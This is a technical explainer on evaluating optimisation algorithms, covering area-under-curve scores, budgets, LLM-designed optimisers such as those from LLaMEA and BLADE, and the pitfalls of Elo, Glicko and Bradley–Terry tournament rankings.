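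The narrower scale is appropriate when the user gains nothing from reducing the error below $10^{-4}$, and the wider one when the user needs a nearly exact solution.

This also happens with real algorithms. Wurth and colleagues compared random search with eleven versions of CMA-ES that adapt their step size differently, on 5,000 MA-BBOB instances in 30 dimensions. Raising the lower bound from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$ moved one version from third place to first and another from fourth to sixth. The scores of the leading versions clustered near 0.2 and 0.6, with the mean in between. For the default version, 16% of the runs in the lower cluster finished below $10^{-8}$, compared with 85% of the other runs. The mean therefore largely measured how many instances an algorithm solved, and the lower bound determined what counted as solved.

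Once the upper bound is above every observed error, raising it further changes the algorithms' scores but not their order. A run that stays at an error of 1 scores 0.20 with an upper bound of $10^2$, 0.33 with $10^4$ and 0.53 with $10^9$. *LLaMEA-BO* (2025) uses $10^4$ in five dimensions and $10^9$ in 10, 20 and 40. In that paper, a language model writes algorithms that fit a statistical model to past evaluations and use it to choose the next point. Van Stein and colleagues raised their bound from $10^2$ in five dimensions to $10^8$ in 30, because some 30-dimensional runs struggled to get below 100. With the old bound, those runs would have scored zero while their error stayed above 100, however much it fell. But when the bound changes with dimension, scores from different dimensions are no longer comparable.

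### Budgets and the scale of time

Stopping earlier favours fast starters. If B needs 6,000 evaluations before its drop, the scores on the usual scale depend on the budget as follows:

| Budget | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 8,000 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 20,000 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The scale of the time axis matters too. The usual AOCC gives every evaluation the same weight. Wurth and colleagues instead spaced their budgets evenly on a logarithmic scale from 100 to 100,000, so the first 1,000 evaluations counted much more. With a budget of 10,000 and a logarithmic axis that starts at the first evaluation, B scores only

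$$\frac{4-\log_{10}6{,}000}{4}\approx0.06,$$

while A still scores 0.30. If a plot uses a logarithmic time axis but the score printed beside it doesn't, the algorithm with the larger area in the plot can have the lower score.

In the 30-dimensional experiment by Wurth and colleagues, the version that led at 100 evaluations lost the lead to five others in turn, then regained it at about 62,000 and kept it up to 100,000. The default version had the highest AOCC but led at only two of the 30 budgets. It is a reasonable choice for someone who knows nothing about the budget, but someone who knows it would usually choose another version.

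*Large-scale benchmarking of multi-objective soft-computing metaheuristics for redundancy allocation* (2025) reports a similar reversal in deciding how many spare components a system should have. Swarm methods dominated at small budgets, while several other methods did well only at very large ones.

Some algorithms also schedule their steps to fit the budget. L-SHADE, a successful version of differential evolution, shrinks its population as it uses up its evaluations. Suppose the population falls steadily from 100 to 4 over 10,000 evaluations. After 1,000 evaluations it still has about 90 members, whereas a run planned for 1,000 would already be down to 4. The longer run's curve doesn't show what the algorithm could achieve with a planned budget of 1,000. For this reason, Wurth and colleagues treat the same algorithm with different planned budgets as separate algorithms.

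Even an algorithm without such a schedule may need a minimum budget. In 30 dimensions, CMA-ES has to learn a matrix with $30\times31/2=465$ separate entries, and *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* describes 1,000 evaluations as too few to learn it.

A generated algorithm should therefore be tested at budgets that were not used to design it, such as a tenth of the design budget and ten times the design budget. *LLaMEA-SAGE* includes such a test, with new evaluation budgets and new dimensions. If the algorithm uses a schedule, it needs a fresh run at each budget that a user would know in advance.

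### What averages over functions hide

Like an EAF plot that combines several functions, an average score can hide complete failures on some of them. It can also hide crossings. Suppose two algorithms have these scores at two moments:

| | A, early | A, late | B, early | B, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Function 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

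The average curves are identical, although the leading algorithm changes over time on both functions. This is another reason to publish curves for each function or group of functions alongside the average.

Comparing the algorithm with random search on each function is a simple way to check for failures. *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics* counts an algorithm as worse than random search if its AOCC is at least 10% lower. A generated algorithm that fails this check on several functions has a serious weakness, even if it beats CMA-ES on average.

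### Function evaluations or seconds?

Counting evaluations ignores the time an algorithm spends deciding what to evaluate next. Suppose algorithm A needs 200 evaluations and almost no time between them. Algorithm B needs only 100, but spends half a second before each one updating a model of the function. By evaluations, B is twice as fast. By time, the winner depends on how long an evaluation takes:

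| Time per evaluation | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 0.5 seconds | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 2,000 seconds | 1,050 seconds |

Willemsen, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2024), in *A methodology for comparing optimization algorithms for auto-tuning*, describe this reversal for programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). These programs have settings, such as how many threads work together, that affect their speed but not what they do. An auto-tuner compiles and runs a program with different settings to find the fastest combination. An old or overheated GPU makes every evaluation slower, which favours algorithms that need few evaluations. Of the 17 auto-tuning publications they reviewed, 12 did not report the time spent tuning.

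Measuring time in seconds has the opposite weakness, because the results also depend on the quality of the code. In another experiment, Wurth and colleagues gave each algorithm 60 seconds on problems with 133 to 320 dimensions. Two implementations of CMA-ES adapted the same full matrix, but one took 8.6 milliseconds per generation and the other took 11.3. The faster one was ahead on 55% to 78% of instances, depending on when they were compared. Versions with a simplified matrix led for the first 34 seconds, and the faster full-matrix version led from 36 seconds onwards.

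A comparison should preferably report both the number of evaluations and the time in seconds. If a generated algorithm wins on evaluations but loses on seconds, it may need better code, or it may suit only problems where each evaluation is slow. Separating the algorithm's own computing time from evaluation time would show which explanation is more likely.

### Generated optimisers for GPU programs

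Willemsen, van Stein and van Werkhoven, in *Automated Algorithm Design for Auto-Tuning Optimizers* (2026), used LLaMEA to write optimisers for this kind of tuning. They combined four GPU programs with six GPUs to get 24 search spaces. They used the 12 spaces from three of the GPUs to guide the design and the other 12 for testing. They had already measured every valid combination of settings, so they knew the true optimum and could simulate each tuning run.

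Their score compares an algorithm with random search throughout the run. If $F_t$ is the fastest running time that the algorithm has found by time $t$, its score at that moment is

$$P_t=\frac{S_{\text{random}}(t)-F_t}{S_{\text{random}}(t)-S_{\text{opt}}},$$

where $S_{\text{random}}(t)$ is the expected best result of random search and $S_{\text{opt}}$ is the optimum. The final score $P$ averages this over time and over search spaces. Zero means no better than random search, and 1 means finding the optimum immediately.

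Suppose the optimum is 10 milliseconds. If random search has reached 14 and the algorithm 11, the score is $3/4=0.75$. If random search later reaches 12 while the algorithm stays at 11, the score drops to 0.5. A falling curve therefore means that random search is catching up, not that the algorithm's solution has got worse. The 2024 methodology recommends plotting the unadjusted results as well.

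The time budget is also based on random search, so harder search spaces get more time. Each run lasts as long as random search would need to close 95% of the gap between the median combination of settings and the best one. If the median combination takes 30 milliseconds and the best takes 10, random search has to find one that takes 11 milliseconds or less. If 1% of combinations are that fast, this takes about 99 evaluations, and multiplying by the average time per evaluation gives the budget in seconds.

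The researchers designed eight algorithms with the model o4-mini, two for each GPU program, keeping the best of five design runs for each algorithm. They ran each algorithm 100 times on every search space. The two best scored about 0.52. They beat a genetic algorithm by 0.126, differential evolution by 0.274, and simulated annealing (a local search that sometimes accepts worse solutions) by 0.282.

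Willemsen and colleagues summarise this as an average improvement of 72.4%. The figure is easy to misread because it refers to the score, not to the speed of the tuned GPU programs, and because it averages over baselines of very different strength. The strongest baseline, the genetic algorithm, has a score that works out at about 0.39, so the lead over it is roughly a third. The genetic algorithm did better on one of the four programs, a heat simulation called Hotspot.

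The comparison with the genetic algorithm and simulated annealing is fair in one important respect, because both were tuned for seven days on the design spaces, although differential evolution was not tuned at all. However, the headline scores cover all 24 search spaces, including the half that guided the design, and the researchers used the same 24 to pick the best two of the eight algorithms. The test spaces also used the same four programs as the design spaces, but on different GPUs. The results are good evidence that generated optimisers can compete with tuned human-designed ones on these programs, but weaker evidence about the size of the lead or about other programs.

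One of the two winners, AdaptiveTabuGreyWolf, adapts to the length of the run. It accepts a solution that is worse by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where

$$T=\max(10^{-4},\,e^{-5b})$$

and $b$ is the share of the budget used, apart from small adjustments when progress stalls. If $\Delta=0.1$, this probability is about 90% at the start, 30% halfway through and practically zero at the end. Doubling the budget would keep the algorithm exploring for twice as long, so its results at this budget may not predict its results at others.

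### Problems with an unknown optimum

An error is the distance from the optimum, but nobody knows the optimum for most practical problems. Researchers often use the best value found so far instead, so a later discovery can change every earlier score. Suppose A's best value on a problem is 100, and no algorithm has found a lower one. A's error counts as zero, so it gets the full score of 1 from the moment it reached 100. If another algorithm then finds 99, A's error becomes 1 and that score drops to 0.2.

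The new reference can even reverse the order of two algorithms whose runs haven't changed. Suppose A and B obtain 10 and 14 on one instance, and 20 and 15 on another, where lower is better. A common way to combine such results is to rescale each instance so that the best known value becomes 0 and a fixed upper bound, here 30, becomes 1:

| Best known value on the second instance | A's average | B's average |
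|---|---|---|
| 15, found by B | 0.167 | 0.100 |
| 0, found later by C | 0.333 | 0.350 |

Adding C's result moves A ahead of B. A study that uses such references should therefore publish them and recalculate all scores whenever they change. It should also check whether its conclusion still holds with a somewhat better reference.

An alternative is to compare the order of results on each instance, which needs no reference. Wurth and colleagues do this with the win probability, which is the probability that one algorithm has a better result than another at a given moment on a random instance. They point out that CMA-ES and differential evolution also use only the order of objective values. If a benchmark squared all its errors, both algorithms would take the same steps as before and the win probability wouldn't change, but the AOCC of a run whose error stays at 0.1 would rise from 0.3 to 0.4.

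The win probability averaged over all budgets has the disadvantage of ignoring the size of each lead. Where the optimum is known, it may agree closely with AOCC. In the 30-dimensional experiment, the two measures ordered 61 of 66 pairs of algorithms the same way.

### When the score was also the design goal

The design loop of van Stein and Bäck selected candidates by AOCC, and the one in the GPU study selected them by $P$. Such a loop keeps whatever raises the score, including changes that few users would want. If a new candidate gains 0.02 on each of 23 functions but drops from 0.45 to 0 on the remaining one, its total still rises by 0.01. The loop would keep it, even though it no longer makes useful progress on one kind of problem.

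New test instances don't remove this problem, because the algorithm can score well on them in the same way. The baseline may also have been designed for a different goal. Nobody had tuned default CMA-ES for AOCC on these functions, so some of ERADS's lead over it may reflect the choice of measure. The tuned CMA-ES is a better comparison in this respect because it was also selected using AOCC. ERADS finished ahead of it despite a slightly lower AOCC, so at least in this case, designing for AOCC did not lead to a poor finish.

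A second measure that the loop never used can reveal such trade-offs. For algorithm selection, Wang and colleagues pair AOCC with a measure based on the expected running time to reach an error of $10^{-2}$. Other options are the share of runs that solve each function and the median error at the end of the budget. In the first example, every run of B reaches $10^{-8}$ and no run of A does, a difference that doesn't depend on the area score's bounds. Researchers should choose the second measure before they see the results, because the generated algorithm will often win on at least one of ten measures by chance.

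## How does an Elo-style tournament rank optimisation algorithms?

In an Elo-style tournament, the players are algorithms, and each match compares two algorithms' results on one problem instance. Only which algorithm wins matters, so researchers never have to average scores from different problems. Elo, the best-known rating system in chess, uses the match results to give each player a rating. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other.

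### From solver runs to matches

For each match, a researcher picks two algorithms, one problem instance and one run of each algorithm on that instance. The run with the better result wins. The result can be the final value, the area score (AOCC) or the time taken to reach a target. These measures can produce different winners. For example, ERADS finished ahead of the tuned CMA-ES but had a slightly lower AOCC.

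Both runs need to use the same instance because values from different instances aren't comparable. BBOB, for example, adds a different constant to each instance, so a value of 12 may be excellent on one and poor on another. The runs also need the same budget, since otherwise an algorithm could win just by running longer.

Very small differences should count as draws. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and results $y_A$ and $y_B$ on a minimisation problem, A's score is

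$$S_A=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } y_A<y_B-\varepsilon\\ \tfrac12&\text{if } |y_A-y_B|\le\varepsilon\\ 0&\text{if } y_A>y_B+\varepsilon.\end{cases}$$

If the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-6}$, two algorithms with errors of $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ draw. Without a tolerance, the second would win because of a difference that few users care about. But the same tolerance doesn't suit every problem. On a delivery route of 20,000 kilometres, $10^{-6}$ kilometres is a millimetre, so a percentage would be more sensible.

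Matches need almost no computation once the solver runs exist, because each stored run can meet many opponents.

### Ratings from wins and losses

If A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score in a match is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

After the match, A's rating changes in proportion to the difference between its actual and expected scores:

$$R_A'=R_A+K(S_A-E_A).$$

The update factor $K$ controls how much one match changes the ratings. Suppose algorithms A and B both start at 1500 and $K=32$. Each has an expected score of 0.5, so if A wins, it gains 16 points and rises to 1516, while B loses 16 and falls to 1484. A's expected score in a rematch is 0.546, so it would gain only 14.5 points for a win but lose 17.5 for a loss.

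Solving the first formula for the difference converts a long-run score share $s$ into rating points:

$$R_A-R_B=400\log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

| A's score share | A's lead in rating points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 70 |
| 75% | 191 |
| 90% | 382 |

Only differences have a meaning. Adding 100 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged.

How draws are counted also affects the ratings. Suppose A wins 40 of 100 matches, loses 20 and draws 40. If each draw counts as half a win, A scores 60% and leads by 70 points. Discarding the draws leaves A with 40 wins in 60 matches and a lead of 120 points. A paper should therefore state both the tolerance and how it counts draws.

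### Why the order of matches matters

Elo updates the ratings after every match, so the same results in a different order can give different ratings. Suppose A wins six of ten matches against B, both start at 1500, and $K=32$:

| Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, with A's six wins first | 1497 | 1503 |
| Elo, with A's four losses first | 1545 | 1455 |
| All ten matches at once | 1535 | 1465 |

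In the first row, A has won more matches but has the lower rating. Giving recent games more weight makes sense for human players, who may have improved. A finished program doesn't change, so the order of its matches carries no information.

Playing more matches doesn't solve this problem if $K$ stays the same. When matches come in random order, the difference between two ratings keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt{174K}$, which is 75 points for $K=32$. With $K=1$ the standard deviation is only 13 points, but the ratings take much longer to move away from their starting values.

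The last row of the table comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which uses Elo's formula for the expected score but estimates all ratings together. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that algorithm $i$ beats algorithm $j$, and $y_{ij}$ is the number of times it did, the fit chooses the ratings that maximise

$$L=\prod_{i<j}p_{ij}^{\,y_{ij}}\,p_{ji}^{\,y_{ji}}.$$

A draw can count as half a win for each side. The product is the same in any order, so the order of the matches has no effect.

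With more than two algorithms, the model also uses indirect evidence. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should lead C by 141 points and beat it 69% of the time. The fit can rate A against C even if they never played each other, as long as one number per algorithm describes their strengths well. If one algorithm wins every match, the model has no finite solution, and a common fix is to add a fictitious draw between each pair.

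evaluma's *elo ranking*, a tutorial for a Python package that compares machine-learning models, takes the Bradley–Terry route despite its name. The package creates matches from the results of individual seeds, counts near-ties as half a win and fits all the ratings at once.

In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) compared ranking methods, including Elo and Bradley–Terry, using human votes between language models' answers. One of their datasets had about 245,000 matches between 57 models, and some models had thirty times as many matches as others. When one model usually beat a second and the second usually beat a third, Bradley–Terry ranked the three in that order in 77% of cases and Elo in 68%. But Elo predicted unseen matches better, with an F1 score (a measure of prediction accuracy, out of 1) of 0.90, against 0.82 for Bradley–Terry.

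On a smaller dataset, in which 11 models each had 501 to 529 matches, all the methods predicted about equally well, and the Bradley–Terry ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with a simple ranking by win rate. This agreement has a mathematical basis, since Bradley–Terry always ranks players by their total score when every pair meets equally often.

*Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (2024) points out that ratings lose their meaning if they depend on which games were played, so researchers should arrange such a balanced tournament when they can. They usually can, because they decide which algorithms run on which instances.

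### Adding an uncertainty

An Elo rating doesn't show how many matches it is based on. The Glicko system adds a rating deviation, which works like a standard error. It usually starts at 350 points and shrinks as a player completes more games. In an example from the documentation of skillratings, a software library, the winner of a match between two new players gains 16 points under Elo but 162 under Glicko, because Glicko makes larger changes to ratings that are still uncertain. The winner's deviation falls to about 290.

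Glicko also gives less weight to results against opponents whose own ratings are uncertain. If the opponent's deviation is $D$, it multiplies the rating difference by

$$g(D)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+3q^2D^2/\pi^2}},\qquad q=\frac{\ln 10}{400},$$

before calculating the expected score. Against an opponent with a deviation of 50, a lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%. Against a newcomer with a deviation of 350, it gives 68%.

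Glicko-2 adds a third number, the volatility, which describes how erratically a player's strength changes. Costa, Lourenço and colleagues (2020), in *Using Skill Rating as Fitness on the Evolution of GANs*, used it to rate neural networks while they were learning. They give the recommended starting values as 1500 for the rating, 350 for the deviation and 0.06 for the volatility, and recommend updating only after each player has played at least 10 to 15 games.

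Volatility is useful for players whose strength changes, as it did for those networks. In Glicko, a player's deviation also grows when the player skips a tournament. Neither feature is much use for finished algorithms, whose strength stays the same. A Bradley–Terry fit with a bootstrap can estimate uncertainty without assuming that strength changes over time.

### Chess ratings for evolutionary algorithms

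In 2014, Veček, Mernik and Črepinšek introduced CRS4EAs, a chess-style method for comparing evolutionary algorithms. They wanted an alternative to significance tests, which they considered easy to misapply. In a conference paper that year, *A Comparison between Different Chess Rating Systems for Ranking Evolutionary Algorithms*, Veček, Črepinšek and colleagues tested four rating systems, including Elo and Glicko-2.

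They ran 15 algorithms 100 times on each of 20 problems, with 100,000 evaluations per run. Eleven of the algorithms were versions of differential evolution, and the others included CMA-ES and random search. All of them used the same programming language, hardware, seeds and stopping rule. The first run of one algorithm met the first run of each other algorithm, the second met the second, and so on, with a draw if the results differed by less than $10^{-6}$. Each pair therefore played 2,000 games, and 30,000 solver runs produced

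$$100\times20\times\frac{15\times14}{2}=210{,}000$$

games in total.

A self-adjusting version of differential evolution came first under Glicko-2 with 1829 points. Next came DE/rand/2/exp, another version of differential evolution, with 1779 and CMA-ES with 1774. CMA-ES won more games than DE/rand/2/exp (19,420 against 18,758), but it also lost more (4,614 against 3,704) and had fewer draws. The Elo ranking was nearly the same, but CMA-ES fell from third to fifth, behind two algorithms with very similar ratings.

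Veček and colleagues argue that ratings are easier to understand than significance tests and detect similar differences. Glicko-2 found 50 significant differences between pairs of algorithms, while the standard procedure of Friedman's test followed by the Nemenyi test found 43. They also value the records of wins, draws and losses, which show, for example, that the best algorithm lost one of its 2,000 games against the worst, and that draws were common among the stronger algorithms but rare among the weaker ones.

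The 50 differences are weaker evidence than they seem, because the 99.7% confidence that Veček and colleagues attach to them depends more on a setting than on the data. They counted two algorithms as different if the intervals of three deviations either side of their ratings did not overlap. Every algorithm ended with a deviation of exactly 50, the minimum they had set, so two algorithms counted as different only if their ratings were more than 300 points apart. Without that minimum, the Glicko-2 formulas would give a deviation of about 3 after 28,000 games, and 98 of the 105 pairs would count as different.

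The ratings themselves contain little more than the win rates. Every algorithm started at 1500 and the ratings changed only once, at the end, so the Glicko-2 formulas reduce to approximately

$$R=1500+1038\,(s-0.5),$$

where $s$ is the algorithm's share of all the points it could have won. DE/rand/2/exp had a share of 76.9%, and the formula gives its published rating of 1779. For a single balanced tournament like this one, a table of score shares would be just as informative and easier to read.

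### BLADE's tournament of mutation prompts

An experiment in *BLADE* used an Elo tournament to compare generated algorithms with CMA-ES. The question was how the design loop should ask a language model to change an existing algorithm. The researchers used LLaMEA with Gemini 2.0 Flash and wrote three prompts. One asked the model to refine the selected algorithm, one asked for a new algorithm different from earlier ones, and one asked the model to refine and simplify. They combined these into five configurations:

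| Configuration | Prompts |
|---|---|
| LLaMEA-1 | Refine |
| LLaMEA-2 | New algorithm |
| LLaMEA-3 | Refine and simplify |
| LLaMEA-4 | Refine or new algorithm, chosen at random |
| LLaMEA-5 | Any of the three, chosen at random |

Each configuration had ten design runs of 100 candidates. The loop kept four parent algorithms and produced twelve new ones in each generation. It scored the candidates by AOCC on 20 five-dimensional MA-BBOB instances, with 10,000 evaluations per solver run. The researchers then tested the 50 resulting algorithms on 50 other instances with ten seeds each.

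On this test, LLaMEA-3 and LLaMEA-5, the two configurations that included the simplifying prompt, seemed the most likely to produce high-scoring algorithms. This judgement is based on box plots rather than a significance test. The simplifying prompt also kept the programs short, and the request for a new algorithm made the code much more varied.

The tournament in *BLADE* had six players, which were CMA-ES and the best algorithm from each of five configurations. Each player had 500 solver runs, and the Elo ratings were calculated from 100,000 matches between pairs of players. LLaMEA-5's algorithm had the highest rating, ahead of CMA-ES and the other four generated algorithms. *BLADE* also describes the algorithms from LLaMEA-2 and LLaMEA-4 as strong compared with CMA-ES.

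The attainment curves were broadly consistent with this. The best algorithms from several configurations, particularly LLaMEA-5, matched or beat CMA-ES, especially late in the run. A user with a small budget therefore has less reason to switch from CMA-ES, which the ratings alone do not show.

The tournament is reasonable evidence that one generated program beats this version of CMA-ES on MA-BBOB in five dimensions. It is weak evidence about the prompts, because each configuration entered only its best algorithm out of ten. LLaMEA-3 did well in the comparison of all ten design runs, but *BLADE* doesn't single out LLaMEA-3's best algorithm in the tournament. It does single out LLaMEA-2's best algorithm, although LLaMEA-2 did less well across the ten runs. Someone choosing a prompt for a single design run should give more weight to the ten design runs than to the Elo ratings.

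*BLADE* doesn't explain how it sets up the matches, including whether every pair of algorithms meets equally often, whether runs with the same seed meet, whether the final value or the area score decides a match, and what counts as a draw. The documentation of its analysis code, iohblade's *Plotting functions*, lists no function for tournaments. *BLADE* doesn't give the update factor either, though the publication it cites for Elo is about sequential estimation.

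The update factor $K$ could greatly affect how precise the ratings are. If the six players were about equally strong and each pair met equally often, the random drawing of matches would give the difference between two ratings a standard error of only about 2.5 points in a Bradley–Terry fit to 100,000 matches. With sequential Elo at $K=32$, the same difference would fluctuate by about 75 points.

A related program documents its drawing rule. According to its manual, Wang, Vermetten and colleagues (2024), in *IOHanalyzer*, let every pair of algorithms meet once per round on every function and in every dimension. For each match, the program draws a random run of each algorithm, and by default the run that reaches a target value sooner wins. It then calculates Glicko-2 ratings from all the games. With six algorithms, 50 functions in one dimension and the default of 100 rounds, this would give

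$$\frac{6\times5}{2}\times50\times100=75{,}000$$

matches, with exactly 5,000 for each pair. This rule guarantees a balanced tournament, but nothing in the documentation shows that *BLADE* uses it.

### When a tournament helps

Tournaments are most useful when a test includes problems scored on different scales. Suppose algorithm A finds a delivery route of 19,900 kilometres and B finds one of 20,000, but A needs 63 bins on a packing problem and B needs 60. Averaging the raw results puts A ahead, 9,981.5 to 10,030, because the route lengths are much larger than the bin counts. In a tournament, each algorithm wins one match. That result doesn't depend on whether the researcher measures the route in kilometres or metres.

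A tournament also works when nobody knows the optimum, because the result of a match between two algorithms doesn't change if a third later finds a better solution. If the optimum is known and the scores share a sensible scale, there is less reason to reduce them to wins and losses, which discards the size of each difference.

With only two algorithms, a rating adds no information beyond the win rate. It becomes more useful when there are many algorithms and some pairs have never been compared directly, for instance because two research groups used different baselines. If both groups tested CMA-ES, a Bradley–Terry fit can link their results, as long as they used comparable problem instances and budgets.

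New algorithms can join a tournament later without anyone repeating the old runs. Adding a seventh algorithm to *BLADE*'s tournament would take 500 solver runs on the same test instances with the same budget, and its results could then be compared with those of the other six. Refitting the Bradley–Terry model would put all seven on one scale, although the new results could also change the gaps between the original six. If the budget is in seconds, researchers have to use the same hardware for the new runs or run the old algorithms again.

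## When does a tournament ranking mislead?

A tournament ranking can put the wrong algorithm first for two reasons. It records only which algorithm won each match, not by how much. It also gives each algorithm a single rating, as if the algorithm were equally strong against every kind of opponent and on every kind of instance.

### Many small wins and one large loss

Suppose algorithm B's solutions have an objective value of 100 on each of ten minimisation instances, while A's have 99.9 on nine of them and 150 on the tenth. A wins 90% of the matches, which gives it a lead of 382 rating points. But its average objective value is 104.9, 4.9% higher than B's.

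A company that pays for every solution should choose B. The rating is the better guide when the large difference matters little in practice, for instance when both errors on the tenth instance are below a billionth.

Treating small differences as draws partly corrects the problem. If a difference below 1% is a draw, A has nine draws and one loss, so its score share drops to 45% and it trails by 35 points. But the rating would still be the same if A's cost on the tenth instance were 1,500.

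Sim and colleagues tested bin-packing heuristics on the Schwerin-1 dataset, which consists of 100 lists of 100 items each. The generated heuristic EoH used the fewest bins, or tied for the fewest, on 81% of the lists. But its average excess over the lower bound was 10.3%, compared with 9.6% for Best-Fit, First-Fit and two other heuristics.

The 81% includes lists where EoH tied for the fewest bins, and ties are common when lists are short and bin counts are whole numbers. Against a rival that had the fewest bins on every list, EoH would draw 81 matches and lose 19, for a score share of 40.5% and a deficit of 67 Elo points. Anyone who publishes a win rate should therefore list wins, draws and losses separately.

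### Cycles

Suppose a benchmark contains three equally common types of instance, and the algorithms finish in this order:

| Instance type | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B on types 1 and 3, B beats C on types 1 and 2, and C beats A on types 2 and 3. Each algorithm beats one rival two thirds of the time and loses to the other two thirds of the time. A balanced tournament gives all three the same rating, so a reader could conclude that the algorithms are interchangeable, even though every pair has a clear winner.

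*Paradoxes in Numerical Comparison of Optimization Algorithms* (Liu, Gehrlein and colleagues, 2019) uses voting theory to analyse cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. It treats each test problem as a voter who ranks the algorithms, and assumes that every ranking is equally likely on every problem. With three algorithms and three problems, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) form a cycle. With three algorithms and many problems, the figure approaches 9%. With six algorithms and many problems, there is about a 32% chance that no algorithm beats all the others.

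A strong algorithm usually beats a weak one on most problems, so real algorithms don't finish in random order. The percentages are therefore most relevant to closely matched algorithms, which are also the ones researchers most need to rank.

Liu and colleagues describe a second paradox, "survival of the nonfittest", which can arise because comparing algorithms in pairs may produce a different winner from comparing them all at once. Suppose three algorithms finish in the order A, B, C on three problems, B, C, A on two and C, B, A on two. A has the most first places, but B and C each beat it on four of the seven problems, and B beats C on five. A tournament correctly puts B on top, whereas a count of first places would put A on top because B and C split the other four.

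### How the other entrants change the order

In the cycle above, A and B have equal ratings. Now add an exact copy of C, which draws with C and has the same results against everyone else. The average scores become

$$\text{A: }\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac23+\frac13+\frac13\right)=\frac49,\qquad \text{B: }\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac13+\frac23+\frac23\right)=\frac59.$$

A Bradley–Terry fit now rates B 58 points above A and predicts that B will win 58% of their matches, but A still beats B two thirds of the time. Nobody has run either algorithm again, and the copy has provided no new information about them.

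*Two Criteria for Performance Analysis of Optimization Algorithms* (Jing, Liu and Liu, 2024) argues that a comparison of two algorithms should not depend on which other algorithms are included. Elo ratings, Bradley–Terry ratings and average ranks all break this rule. The problem can also arise outside tournaments because, as *Absolute Ranking* (2024) notes, hypothesis tests and Bayesian methods often use ranks to combine results measured on different scales.

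Generated algorithms make this problem more likely because a design loop produces many versions of the same program. If ten of them enter a tournament and share a weakness on functions with narrow valleys, any algorithm that handles narrow valleys well gains points against all ten. Even the best programs from separate design runs may be related. In the *BLADE* tournament, five of the six algorithms came from the same language model and design system.

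Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing the entrants before seeing any results and admitting one program from each family. If they want to keep several programs from a family, they can give them the combined weight of one entrant. With half weight for C and half for its copy, A and B are level again. Researchers can also leave out each entrant in turn and check whether the order of the others changes. If they only want to know whether A beats B, they can use the direct results between the two, without any ratings.

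### Reused matches

With ten runs each, two algorithms in *BLADE*'s tournament can meet in $10\times10=100$ ways on each of the 50 instances, so the number of distinct matches between the six players is

$$\frac{6\times5}{2}\times50\times100=75{,}000.$$

Only 75,000 different matches are possible, so the tournament's 100,000 matches must include repeats. If every pairing was equally likely in each draw, about 55,000 of the possible matches were played. A computer can easily calculate all 75,000 outcomes once, which removes the randomness of the draw, and running more matches would add no evidence.

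The 75,000 matches are far from independent. Each solver run takes part in 50 of them, so one lucky run can produce up to 50 wins. The matches also draw on the same 50 instances.

Suppose A's share of wins against B varies between instances with a standard deviation of 0.4, because A nearly always wins on some and nearly always loses on others. The standard error of its average share is then

$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{50}}\approx0.057,$$

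or about 39 rating points if the two are evenly matched. An even split of 100,000 matches gives each pair 6,667. Treating these as independent would reduce the standard error to 0.006, or about 4 points, so a lead of 20 points would look decisive when it could easily be luck.

A bootstrap gives a more honest interval if it resamples the instances and solver runs instead of the matches:

1. Draw 50 instances at random from the original 50, allowing repeats.
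2. For each drawn instance and each algorithm, draw ten of its ten runs, again allowing repeats.
3. Compare all the drawn runs of each pair on each drawn instance, and fit the Bradley–Terry model to the results.
4. Record the difference between the two ratings of interest.
5. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Drawing new instances already captures some of the variation between runs, so resampling the runs as well makes the interval slightly too wide. A researcher who cares only about these 50 instances should resample just the runs. Either way, the interval should be for the difference between the two ratings, because separate intervals don't account for both algorithms having run on the same instances.

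### What happens when the rating model is wrong?

A bootstrap measures the effect of chance but can't correct a rating model that doesn't fit the results. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, give an example with five players, numbered from strongest to weakest. Player 2 beats player 3 in 60% of their games and does at least as well against everyone else. But the schedule contains only four pairings, all equally common:

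| Pairing | First player's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 99% |
| 2 against 4 | 70% |
| 3 against 5 | 99% |
| 4 against 5 | 51% |

Player 3 gets a high rating for beating player 5. Player 2 would beat player 5 just as often, but they never meet. The model can compare players 2 and 5 only through player 4, whose results suggest that player 2 is not much better than player 5. With unlimited data, player 3's rating would be 644 points above player 2's.

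Tang and colleagues then simulated 10,000 games and resampled them 100 times. With player 5's rating set to zero, the 90% intervals were 125 to 203 points for player 2 and 726 to 813 points for player 3. The intervals are far apart, but they wrongly place player 3 above player 2. If every pair met equally often, player 2 would score 57.5% and player 3 would score 50%, so player 2 would be rated higher.

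Even with a balanced schedule, the algorithm ranked first can lose to a rival more often than it wins. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. B ranks first because it wins 70% of its matches on average, while A wins only 55%. Whether B deserves first place depends on whether the user wants the algorithm that beats each rival more often than not or the one with the most wins overall.

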